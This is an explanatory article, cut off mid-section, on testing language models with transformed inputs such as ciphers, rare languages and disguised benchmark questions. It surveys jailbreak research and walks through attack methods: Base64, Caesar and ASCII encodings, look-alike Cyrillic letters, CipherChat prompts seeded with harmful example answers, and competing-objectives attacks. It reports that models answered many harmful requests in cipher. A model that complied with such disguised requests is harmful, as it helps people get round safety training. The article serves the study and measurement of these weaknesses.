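# Testing AI models with input transformations outside their training: ciphers, rare languages, altered images and disguised questions

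## What is learned by changing the form of an input and keeping its content?

In input-transformation testing, a tester puts a request, a test question or an image into an unfamiliar form with the same content, then compares an AI model's responses to the two versions. The new form may be a cipher, a language with little presence on the web, a puzzle with its names swapped, or a photograph with its colours inverted. Safety researchers use the method to find harmful requests that a model declines in ordinary English but answers in another form. Researchers who study benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use it to check whether a high score came from skill or from earlier exposure to the questions. The method can also bring out abilities, or passages of text, that a model does not normally display.

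These uses share the premise that developers usually train any one behaviour on far fewer kinds of input than the language model can read.

### What the training covers

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text but is an unreliable assistant. Developers make it more reliable through post-training. They train it to imitate example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then, in many cases, on tasks that reward correct answers. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

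Most companies don't publish the proportions of their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists every collection by size. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The set of example prompts for the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, has 2,152,112 entries, of which 110,295, or about 5%, come from the three safety collections. Even at a generous estimate of a thousand tokens each, the safety examples would equal roughly one fifty-thousandth of the pretraining text.

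Those examples are more varied than a list of blunt requests. One of the three collections draws on the training set that *WildGuard* (2024) describes, which has 86,759 items and includes direct and adversarial requests, both harmful and harmless. But a collection of that size cannot include every cipher, dialect and file format that appears in the trillions of tokens used for pretraining. Researchers call an input off-distribution when it is unlike the inputs used in the training that shaped the behaviour under test. A request in Morse code can therefore be familiar from pretraining but off-distribution for safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named this "mismatched generalization".

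Training a behaviour on a narrow set of data can leave it weaker on other inputs, but doesn't always, so the gap has to be measured. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, note that open safety data are mostly English. They tested openly available models on 200 harmful English requests and on variants of them in dozens of other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave unsafe answers to none of the English requests and to 13.7% of the translated variants. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both conditions. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), the reverse of what narrow English training would suggest. When Neuwinger and colleagues gave several smaller models extra multilingual safety training, refusals also improved in languages that the new data left out, by nearly as much as in the languages it included.

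### The basic comparison

Write *x* for the plain input, the request, question or image as it stood at the start. A transformation *T* is a change to the form of *x* that should leave its content, and so the right response, unchanged. The tester gives the model both *x* and *T(x)* and compares what comes back. Take one harmless question:

- Plain English: What is the capital of Norway?
- Rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet: Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Abejnl?
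- Welsh: Beth yw prifddinas Norwy?

The right answer is Oslo every time. A model may reply in Welsh or in cipher, so the tester has to convert the replies to a common form before comparing them. One mismatch means little, because a model can answer the same input differently on two runs. Researchers therefore apply *T* to a set of inputs and compare rates, such as accuracy or the refusal rate (the share of requests the model declines).

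The transformations fall into five main families.

| Family | What changes | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings and ciphers | The letters or bytes, by a fixed rule | The rot-13 line above; Morse code |
| Languages | The language, often a low-resource language (one with little text in the training data) | The Welsh line above |
| Renamed symbols | Names, variables or spelling, while the steps to the solution stay the same | "If x + 2 = 5, what is x?" becomes "If k + 2 = 5, what is k?" |
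| Genre or format | The kind of text that carries the request | The Norway question as a line of verse, or as an entry in a data file |
| Image changes | Colours, orientation or texture | A photograph of a cat as a colour negative |

Transformations differ in how well they preserve content. Rot-13 loses nothing, since applying it twice restores the original exactly. Translation shifts shades of meaning, and a poor translation can lose the main point altogether. Replacing the familiar names in a logic puzzle with invented ones preserves the logic but removes whatever help the familiar names gave.

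### An older idea from software testing

Software engineers arrived at the same comparison for a different reason. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the output is right, but many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that the program's answer is the shortest, but if every link runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. A tester can therefore swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the true distance.

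Their example with linear equations also shows that a correct answer can hide a fault. They gave three equations in three unknowns to a program with a planted bug, and it returned the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3). Substituting those numbers back into the equations would not have revealed the bug. But when they swapped the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

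Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, carried the method over to language models. In their notation a metamorphic relation has the form

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where *f* is the model, R_i is a relation between two inputs, and R_o is the relation that ought then to hold between the outputs. If x₂ paraphrases x₁, for instance, the two answers should agree. They collected 191 such relations from 44 earlier papers. Some of these call for the output to change, as when the tester adds a "not" to a sentence, and so fall outside the definition of a transformation used here. The commonest kind calls for equivalent outputs, which is exactly the comparison of *x* with *T(x)*.

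They then ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 561,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests broke the expected relation, though the rate ranged from almost zero to 80% across relations. Some of these failures were due to chance. Of the 99,099 failing cases they reran, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in more than half.

Of 967 violations that the three researchers inspected by hand, 62% were real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was a transformation that had changed the text too much or too little. One simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a model can hardly be blamed for not recognizing. The method also missed errors. In about 27% of tests, the outputs stood in the expected relation even though the model's original answer was wrong. The method therefore measures consistency, and correctness only indirectly. *LLMORPH*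 (2026), a later paper on the software behind these tests, still describes metamorphic testing of language models as underexplored.

### Three explanations for a difference

A broken relation in the equation solver always meant a bug, because swapping two equations never changes the solution. A language model that answers the Norway question in English but fails in rot-13 has also broken the relation, but it may just be unable to read rot-13. The interesting explanations involve properties of the model that the plain input would not reveal, and they predict different results.

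If a model's safety training has a gap, the model should refuse a harmful request in plain English but answer the same request when it is written in cipher or another language. An off-topic reply is not evidence of a gap, because the model may not have understood the request.

Testers use disguised questions to probe for memorisation, which here means answering from a stored copy of the item rather than from general knowledge of the subject or reasoning. Memorisation becomes possible through contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. A disguised question replaces names, symbols or spelling but keeps the steps to the solution the same. A model that works out the answer should do about as well as it did on the original, while a model that depends on the familiar wording should be less accurate.

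That prediction assumes the disguise is thorough enough to block recall. Cho and colleagues noticed models "responding too well" on badly garbled inputs, and thought the models had probably trained on the public datasets the questions came from. A few intact words may be enough for a model to recall a memorized answer. Memorization can therefore appear as suspiciously steady performance when inputs are lightly damaged, as well as a collapse when they are thoroughly disguised, so a tester who tries only one strength of transformation could miss it.

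If a model is withholding an ability or text, changing the form of the input should draw out something it does not produce when asked plainly, such as a correct solution or a passage from its training data. Elicitation is the general name for attempts to draw out such abilities or text. A model can withhold output without intending to, for example because post-training made that output rare.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

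If a model solves a problem under *T* that it failed in plain form, it can solve the problem, unless it guessed or the instructions that came with the transformation contained a hint. On a four-option question, a guess will be right a quarter of the time. Once guessing and hints are excluded, one clear case is enough to show that the model can produce the behaviour, but not how often it does.

Suppose a model scores 90% on plain questions and 40% on the same questions in rot-13. The scores alone don't show why it did worse. It might have relied on memorised answers that it couldn't recall when the questions were in cipher. It might equally have failed to decode some questions, got one letter wrong in a crucial name, or decoded the questions correctly but answered wrongly because it couldn't decipher and solve them at the same time.

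When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in 2023, they sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and "unclear" responses, in which the model had not understood the altered request or had gone off topic. Without the "unclear" category, a scorer would have to count a muddled reply to an enciphered request either as a refusal, which makes the model look safer than it is, or as an answer, which makes it look more dangerous.

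*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, argues that behavioural tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound, unless the model cooperates. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration if it doesn't state how the testers elicited the capability. The audit cites the evaluation group Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a bare test and then succeed with better elicitation. By the same reasoning, a model's failure on a question written in rot-13 shows only how it performs when the question is in rot-13.

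A few cases can be strong evidence of a safety gap or a withheld ability, because the model does something with the transformed input that it didn't do with the original. The evidence for reliance on memory is usually that the model fails at something it could do with the original, so it needs much more support from control conditions, starting with a separate test of whether the model can read the transformed input at all.

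### Optimised inputs and altered weights

Researchers have other ways to provoke unusual behaviour, and the results support different conclusions. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, defines an adversarial attack as a deliberately crafted change to the input that causes incorrect or undesirable output. Attackers often find such changes by optimisation, in which a program repeatedly tests small edits and keeps those that move the output towards the target. With full access to the model's weights, the program can calculate which edits are most promising. The result may be a string of characters that is meaningless to people, or an image with changes too faint to see.

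A transformation is a rule that the tester fixes in advance and applies to every item, and anyone who knows the rule can read the transformed text. The tester can therefore measure what share of ordinary requests get a different response when put into that form, whereas an optimised input shows that a bad input exists and that a searcher can find it with enough attempts.

A tester who tries many transformations and counts a success whenever any of them works is in effect running a small search. Neuwinger and colleagues placed each of a set of harmful requests inside ten different wrappers of surrounding text. Ten attempts uncovered more failures than one, but they attribute the increase to the extra attempts rather than to more powerful individual wrappers. Readers should likewise treat a study's best result out of fifty ciphers as the product of a search.

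Lin and colleagues distinguish attacks that exploit a model's powers of generalisation, such as its command of many languages, from "model manipulation", which alters the weights, internal activity or settings. If a researcher trains a model further on a few hundred examples and a new behaviour emerges, the extra training may have uncovered the behaviour or taught it. Transforming the input leaves the weights unchanged, so any behaviour that appears came from the model as its developer released it. The model can still learn from worked examples in the prompt, and instructions that explain a cipher often include them.

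## What must a transformed input be compared with?

A model might be scored as refusing 99 of 100 harmful requests written in a cipher because it recognised that they were harmful, because it refuses everything written in that cipher, or because it couldn't read the cipher and gave garbled replies that the scorer counted as refusals. Testers tell these cases apart with controls, which are extra inputs or measurements that each rule out a wrong conclusion.

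| Control | What the tester does | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain input | Sends the same requests untransformed | Crediting the transformation with something the model does anyway |
| Matched harmless requests | Puts harmless requests on the same topics through the same transformation | Mistaking refusal of a format for recognition of harm |
| Template-only control | Wraps the instructions that accompany the transformation around ordinary text | Blaming the encoding for an effect of the instructions |
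| Decoding check | Asks the model, separately, to decode the text and restate it | Mistaking inability to read for caution |
| Echo screen | Recalculates the result without responses that merely repeat the input | Counting repetition as refusal |
| Noise estimate | Works out how far identical models would differ by chance | Ranking models on differences that mean little |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran all six on a group of openly available models. They also report their own mistakes, several of which show what happens when a control is missing.

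### Plain inputs and harmless requests

Comparing a transformed input with its plain version can expose a bad set of test requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of attacks. The models in that comparison had complied with 31% to 52% of the requests in plain form. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model answers that request when it is written in cipher, the answer isn't evidence of a gap in its safety training.

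The plain input also needs as many attempts as the transformed one. If a model answers a request on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one answer in *K* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*K*. That is 98% for 392 attempts, the number used per request in one attack study. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times, at a setting that makes its output more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. Most of the elaborate attacks in the original comparison had scored below 60% on that model with about as many attempts, although a different judge rated them.

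Harmless requests should match the harmful ones in topic, so that the model can't separate the two groups by subject alone. JailbreakBench, a public test set, pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme, such as defamation. Subtracting one refusal rate from the other gives the harm gap:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The gap is 1 if a model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often.

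Wei and colleagues also tried each of their attacks on one harmless prompt, but a single prompt can't give a rate. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rewrote 50 harmful requests to be safe while keeping the alarming vocabulary, then put them through five ciphers. Gemini-1.5-Flash wrongly treated up to 16% as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks of this kind and found that only this one reported such a rate for transformed harmless requests.

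### Four models and one encoding

Zhang and colleagues sent all 200 JailbreakBench requests to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Their main encoding replaces 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same. The word "peace" can be spelled entirely in Cyrillic without a reader noticing, but a language model receives different tokens. The table gives the refusal rates, each based on 100 requests.

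| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: encoded | Harmless: plain | Harmless: encoded | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.69 | | |

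In plain English, Mistral refuses far fewer harmful requests than the other three models. Under the encoding, all four refuse more than 90%, so a study that sent only encoded harmful requests would make them look about equally safe. It might even suggest that the encoding makes Mistral safer. On harmless requests, the models' refusal rates are nearly the same in plain English but have a spread of 0.69 under the encoding.

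Llama's harm gap falls from 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 to 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. Qwen's falls from 0.92 − 0.11 = 0.81 to 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61. The two models differ by 0.08 on encoded harmful requests but by 0.61 in the resulting harm gap. Mistral's loss of 0.09 could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

A model that refuses everything in a format gives no evidence that its safety training taught it to recognise harm in that format. One could still defend Llama's behaviour, because few people have an innocent reason to write in disguised Cyrillic and a developer might be happy for the model to refuse all such text. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this.

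The encoded refusal rates are also close to the maximum of 1. Anything that makes a model refuse more of everything will therefore shrink the harm gap, because the harmless rate has more room to rise than the harmful rate. Llama's tendency to refuse might still be stronger for the harmful requests in some way that a yes-or-no score can't measure. Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether this is so with 100 requests per condition. The results also don't show how frontier models behave, because all four models are small and date from 2024.

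### The instructions or the characters?

The encoded requests had different characters from the plain ones and also came in a template that introduced the text as encoded. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues put plain requests inside the same template. They measured all three conditions in a new run, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, template only | Harm gap, encoded | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
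|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

For Llama, the template accounts for 0.83 − 0.16 = 0.67 of a total loss of 0.84. The template alone, with no characters changed, raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.10 to 0.83. For Qwen, the template accounts for a loss of 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02, and the changed characters account for 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. Someone comparing only plain and encoded requests would have attributed both losses to the encoding, which would be mostly wrong for Llama.

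The subtraction doesn't cleanly separate the template's effect from that of the encoded characters. In the template-only condition, the model gets a template that introduces encoded text, followed by ordinary English, and it may react to that mismatch as well as to the template's wording. A fourth condition, encoded text with no template, would measure the effect of the characters alone. Without it, the last column measures only the effect of adding them when the template is already present. For Tülu, that effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

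### Reading and repeating

These results would mean little if the models couldn't read the look-alike letters. In the decoding check, they correctly restated between 88% and 98% of the harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues at first skipped this check for harmless requests, so the models might have refused more of those because they understood fewer. When the researchers later ran it, three of the models restated both kinds about equally well. Tülu correctly restated 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones, a difference too small to explain its harm gap.

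On two encodings that no model could read, the measured refusal rate was close to 100% for harmful and harmless requests alike. A researcher who sent only harmful requests in those encodings would report nearly perfect safety. In 2023, Wei and colleagues counted such failures separately as "unclear". This category included 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. In Handa and colleagues' tests, Gemini-1.5-Flash read most of the ciphers badly, and this lowered the number of harmless requests it appeared to refuse, rather than raising it.

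The decoding check also needs careful scoring. Zhang and colleagues first accepted only exact or nearly exact restatements and failed a model for one wrong word. After they relaxed this rule, 328 results changed from "could not decode" to "decoded", and none changed the other way. Comprehension is equally an issue in studies of low-resource languages. LingOly-TOO, a set of disguised linguistics puzzles, used a human control group to test whether the disguise itself made the puzzles harder.

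A model that can't do anything useful with an encoded request often copies it back. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to identify refusals and instructed it to count repetition as refusal. When they gave it 1,500 encoded requests with no response attached, it classified all of them as refusals. They therefore dropped responses that repeated the input, recalculated the harm gap, and discarded any result that changed by more than half the width of its confidence interval. Look-alike letters passed this check for all four models. Two other encodings, one using wide versions of ordinary characters and one inserting invisible characters between letters, failed it for three of the four.

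This screen doesn't catch everything. The judge's definition of refusal also covered irrelevant replies, and when two AI models from other companies relabelled a sample, they classed 63% and 49% of the judge's "refusals" as repetition or irrelevance. So the refusal rates in the tables are better read as the share of requests that a model didn't help with, for whatever reason. The screen also tends to exclude encodings with larger harm gaps, which biases the remaining results somewhat towards the paper's main finding.

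### Differences due to chance

Four identical models would get different scores on 100 requests by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the scores would vary by simulating four identical models 20,000 times. On encoded harmful requests, the typical gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.04, and it exceeded 0.07 in only 5% of simulations. The gap between the real models was 0.08, so the difference is probably real but too small to rank them by. On encoded harmless requests, the typical simulated gap was 0.08, and the real gap was 0.69.

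Their first simulation put the probability of a spread as large as 0.08 at 12%. It treated each model's results as independent, although all four had answered the same 100 requests. Identical models would tend to agree about which requests are easy to refuse and which are borderline. Once the simulation took account of this, the probability fell to 3%.

Repeating a test also produces slightly different results. Zhang and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely token every time, yet only 12% to 58% of responses were identical on a second run. Between 1% and 4% of the refusal verdicts changed, and the harm gap moved by 0.01 to 0.06. Qwen's two encoded gaps, 0.61 and 0.55, differ by about as much as the largest of those movements.

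### A second encoding gave a different answer

Besides look-alike letters, only one of the seven encodings that Zhang and colleagues screened was usable on more than one model. It replaces ordinary letters with the bold letters that Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, provides for mathematics. Under this encoding, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 0.18, compared with zero for look-alike letters. Qwen's gap was 0.77, nearly its plain value. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters and scored 100% refusal on both kinds of request, so it has no meaningful gap. Llama's total loss of discrimination was therefore found in only one model under one encoding, and is weak evidence about encodings in general.

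Tülu's results show that similar harm gaps can hide very different refusal rates. In the run that compared the two encodings, Tülu had a gap of 0.93 − 0.51 = 0.42 with look-alike letters and 0.44 − 0.06 = 0.38 with bold ones. But with look-alike letters it refused about half of the harmless requests, while with bold letters it failed to refuse more than half of the harmful ones. That difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about misuse, so a study needs to report both refusal rates along with the gap.

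### The same model at three stages of training

Comparing four models can't show why they differ, because their developers changed the data, the methods and the starting weights together. Tülu 3 allows a more controlled comparison, since Lambert, Morrison and colleagues published its whole post-training recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) and the Allen Institute released the version produced by each stage. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions with the look-alike letters.

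| After training on | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Encoded: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Pairs of better and worse responses | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Tasks that reward correct answers | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

A tester who looked only at encoded harmful requests would see the refusal rate fall from 0.99 to 0.94, a change of five requests that could be due to chance. Over the same training, the encoded harm gap rose by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38), which means the model had become much better at telling harmful from harmless requests in the encoding. But it had improved by almost the same amount in plain English, so the encoded gap was still 0.34 smaller than the plain one at the end, compared with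 0.35 at the start.

Nearly all of the improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Lambert and colleagues report that adding contrastive prompts to the example responses helped stop the model from refusing safe requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version trained on those examples still refused 45 of the 100 plain harmless requests, and the big drop in refusals came with the next stage.

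Zhang and colleagues first analysed these versions without a baseline of plain requests. They saw refusals of encoded harmless requests fall steadily and concluded that training was repairing the damage from the encoding. They withdrew the claim because refusals of plain requests had fallen too. They had also not applied their echo screen to this experiment, and when they did, four of the nine encoded results failed, all from the encodings that used wide or invisible characters.

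The paper lists twelve such defects, half of which made models look safer than they were. The causes included missing baselines, repetition scored as refusal, and successful decoding recorded as failure, so that the results left out requests the model had understood. Zhang and colleagues think this is not a coincidence, because a broken safety test usually shows no successful attacks, and few people look for bugs when the result is good.

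### Errors by automated judges

Most studies score responses with an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model with grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. The specialised classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three small chat models caught 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful responses. Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better wording might have helped, but a study's main result could still depend on which judge it uses.

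*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used 6,642 human labels to test automated judges on responses to attacks, and found the judges only slightly better than guessing. However, the sample was hard because it contained only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

For transformation tests, the worry is that a judge may be accurate on ordinary prose and much less so on verse, cipher or Welsh. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the responses could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues work out what such errors do to a comparison. If α is the true share of harmful responses, the judge will on average report

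TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that it flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. They imagine two systems that both give harmful responses half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If it flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless responses from one system, it reports 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. If the figures for the other system are 76% and 16%, it reports 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46.

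If the two systems were replaced by a single model's plain and encoded responses, the judge alone could create a 14-point effect. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, so a tester has to check the judge separately on each kind of response. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs and found that one judge, meant to detect successful attacks, flagged 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless requests, which involved no attack. They stopped reporting attack success and reported only refusal rates.

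### Was the transformation new to the model?

These controls can all show that a transformation changed a model's behaviour, but not that the transformation was off-distribution. Anyone who blames a gap in safety training needs to show that too, and to do so they have to know what the developer trained the model on.

Developers disclose little of this. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year, and training data was among the weakest areas. Companies that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose much about its training data. Meta and Alibaba, which made the Llama and Qwen models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, both scored in the bottom half.

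European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". Enforcement began in August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a register kept by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but have none. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. An earlier AIAL assessment, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), criticised most developers for naming Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used, and many for being vague about synthetic data. Even complete answers on those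 points wouldn't tell a tester whether the examples used in safety training included Morse code.

Models with published training data are the best alternative. Anyone can search Tülu 3's post-training data for a given encoding, but the model was built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public. The Olmo models' training data are public from pretraining onwards. A search for rot-13 can still miss other letter-substitution ciphers, from which a model could learn much the same skill.

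Another option is to invent a transformation. Handa and colleagues designed two ciphers, one based on a grid and one that substitutes words, and reported attack success of up to 40% on GPT-4o. A model trained before these ciphers were invented can't have seen them, though it may have seen similar ones, since many older ciphers also substitute words. But the tester has to explain a new cipher in the prompt, which makes the template-only control more important, and the model is more likely to fail the decoding check.

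Publishing a test makes it less novel to later models. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried role-play prompts from a public website that collected attacks. One of them worked on 75% of their harmful requests to GPT-4, but none of the role-play attacks worked on Claude v1.3, which refused even a harmless question in that form. They took this as evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play. If so, the same form was off-distribution for GPT-4 but familiar to Claude v1.3, which was released the same spring. Developers can add a published attack to their safety data or train separate classifiers on encoded requests, and the paper describing it may end up in the next pretraining crawl. A tester can keep a transformation private so that it stays novel for longer, but then nobody else can check the result.

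## Do models still refuse harmful requests written in ciphers and odd formats?

In 2023, leading chat models answered many harmful requests written in cipher that they refused in plain English, as long as they could read the cipher. Most of the detailed figures come from that period. Developers have since changed how they teach models to refuse, and OpenAI says its newer method carries over to unfamiliar inputs. But Handa and colleagues argue that better reasoning has made models easier to attack with ciphers invented for the purpose.

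### Base64 and two explanations

Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalisation as one of two reasons why safety training fails. It occurs when a model can read a form of input that its safety training never covered.

Wei and colleagues called the other reason competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to avoid harm. A prompt can make these aims conflict by adding innocent-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. To test this, they kept the harmful requests the same and changed only the added instructions. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests with one set of instructions and 6% with a neutral version of that set. It answered 25% with another set and none with the opposite instructions.

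The paper's main example of mismatched generalisation was Base64. The full attack encoded the request and asked for an encoded reply, and two other versions did only one of these. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

| Request | Reply asked for | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 | Plain | 9% | 0% |
| Plain | Base64 | 6% | 3% |
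| Base64 | Base64 | 34% | 38% |

Each request accounts for about three percentage points, so encoding only the request got two more answers from GPT-4 than plain English did, and no answers from Claude. The raw encoded text did slightly better, at 16% on GPT-4 and 3% on Claude. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, but the results for the two differ by a single request on each model, and in opposite directions.

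Mismatched generalisation doesn't fully explain why the combination worked. Wei and colleagues suggest that the opening words of a reply affect whether the model refuses, and that encoding the reply disrupts this effect. Their competing-objectives attacks exploit the same weakness, so the best-known example of mismatched generalisation probably has both causes. Their most effective attack on GPT-4 deliberately combined the two. It succeeded on 94% of the requests, and on 93% of a larger set of 317 that they hadn't looked at while designing it.

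They also predicted that the problem would grow as models became more capable. Base64 attacks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo only because it couldn't read Base64. GPT-4 was poor at rot-13, and 62% of its replies were too muddled to classify (91% for Claude), but a successor might read it fluently. Nobody outside the companies could inspect the models' training data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

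### Which models could use which ciphers

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested the forecast with a wider range of ciphers. Their framework, CipherChat, prompts the model to converse in a named cipher, with an explanation of how the cipher works and three examples of an assistant giving harmful answers. The examples and the request are in cipher, and a program converts the model's reply back into ordinary text. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, in English and Chinese, with 199 requests in each of 11 areas of harm.

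First they checked whether the models could hold a conversation in each cipher. Human annotators read 50 replies per cipher and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. GPT-4 then judged which replies were unsafe. The table shows the English results for requests about crime. The Caesar cipher shifts every letter a fixed number of places, Atbash reverses the alphabet, and ASCII replaces each character with its standard computer code.

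| Cipher | GPT-3.5 Turbo: valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unsafe | GPT-4: valid | GPT-4: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| None, with harmful examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Atbash | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |

Across all 11 areas, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 72.1% of prompts written in ASCII codes, and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 23.7%. Yuan and colleagues took this as evidence that more powerful models are less safe when prompted in cipher.

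The two columns for each model allow a closer look. If garbled replies are never unsafe, then

share unsafe = share valid × share unsafe among the valid.

For GPT-4 in ASCII, the last term is 68.3 / 100, or about 68%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it is 37.2 / 48, or about 78%. GPT-3.5 Turbo could read fewer of the requests, but it was no safer on those it could read. The estimate is rough, because the 48% comes from only 50 replies and the true rate could easily be 35% or 60%, but it doesn't support the idea that GPT-4's safety training transferred less well. In Chinese, GPT-4 was clearly safer in one encoding, Unicode codes. Both models could usually converse in it (72% valid replies for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98% for GPT-4), but GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 10.7% of the crime requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 26.6%.

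A model that can read a cipher also doesn't always comply with harmful requests written in it. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII requests and unsafe replies to none, though it couldn't use Caesar at all. Of the five other models Yuan and colleagues tested, Falcon-Chat and three sizes of Llama 2 gave no valid replies in Caesar, and text-davinci-003 gave valid replies 8% of the time. All five mostly failed at ASCII too, so their low rates of unsafe replies aren't evidence that their safety training worked.

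### A cipher that enciphered nothing

Yuan and colleagues also tested a condition they named SelfCipher, which keeps the instructions about communicating in code and the three harmful examples, but has the examples, the request and the reply all in ordinary language. Surprisingly, GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies to 70.9% of the English crime requests in this condition, more than with ASCII and nearly as many as with Caesar.

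SelfCipher is in effect a template-only control, although Yuan and colleagues presented it as a new attack. It raises the possibility that the instructions and examples did most of the work in the real ciphers too. They removed or replaced parts of the prompt, which makes it possible to check. These are GPT-4's unsafe rates:

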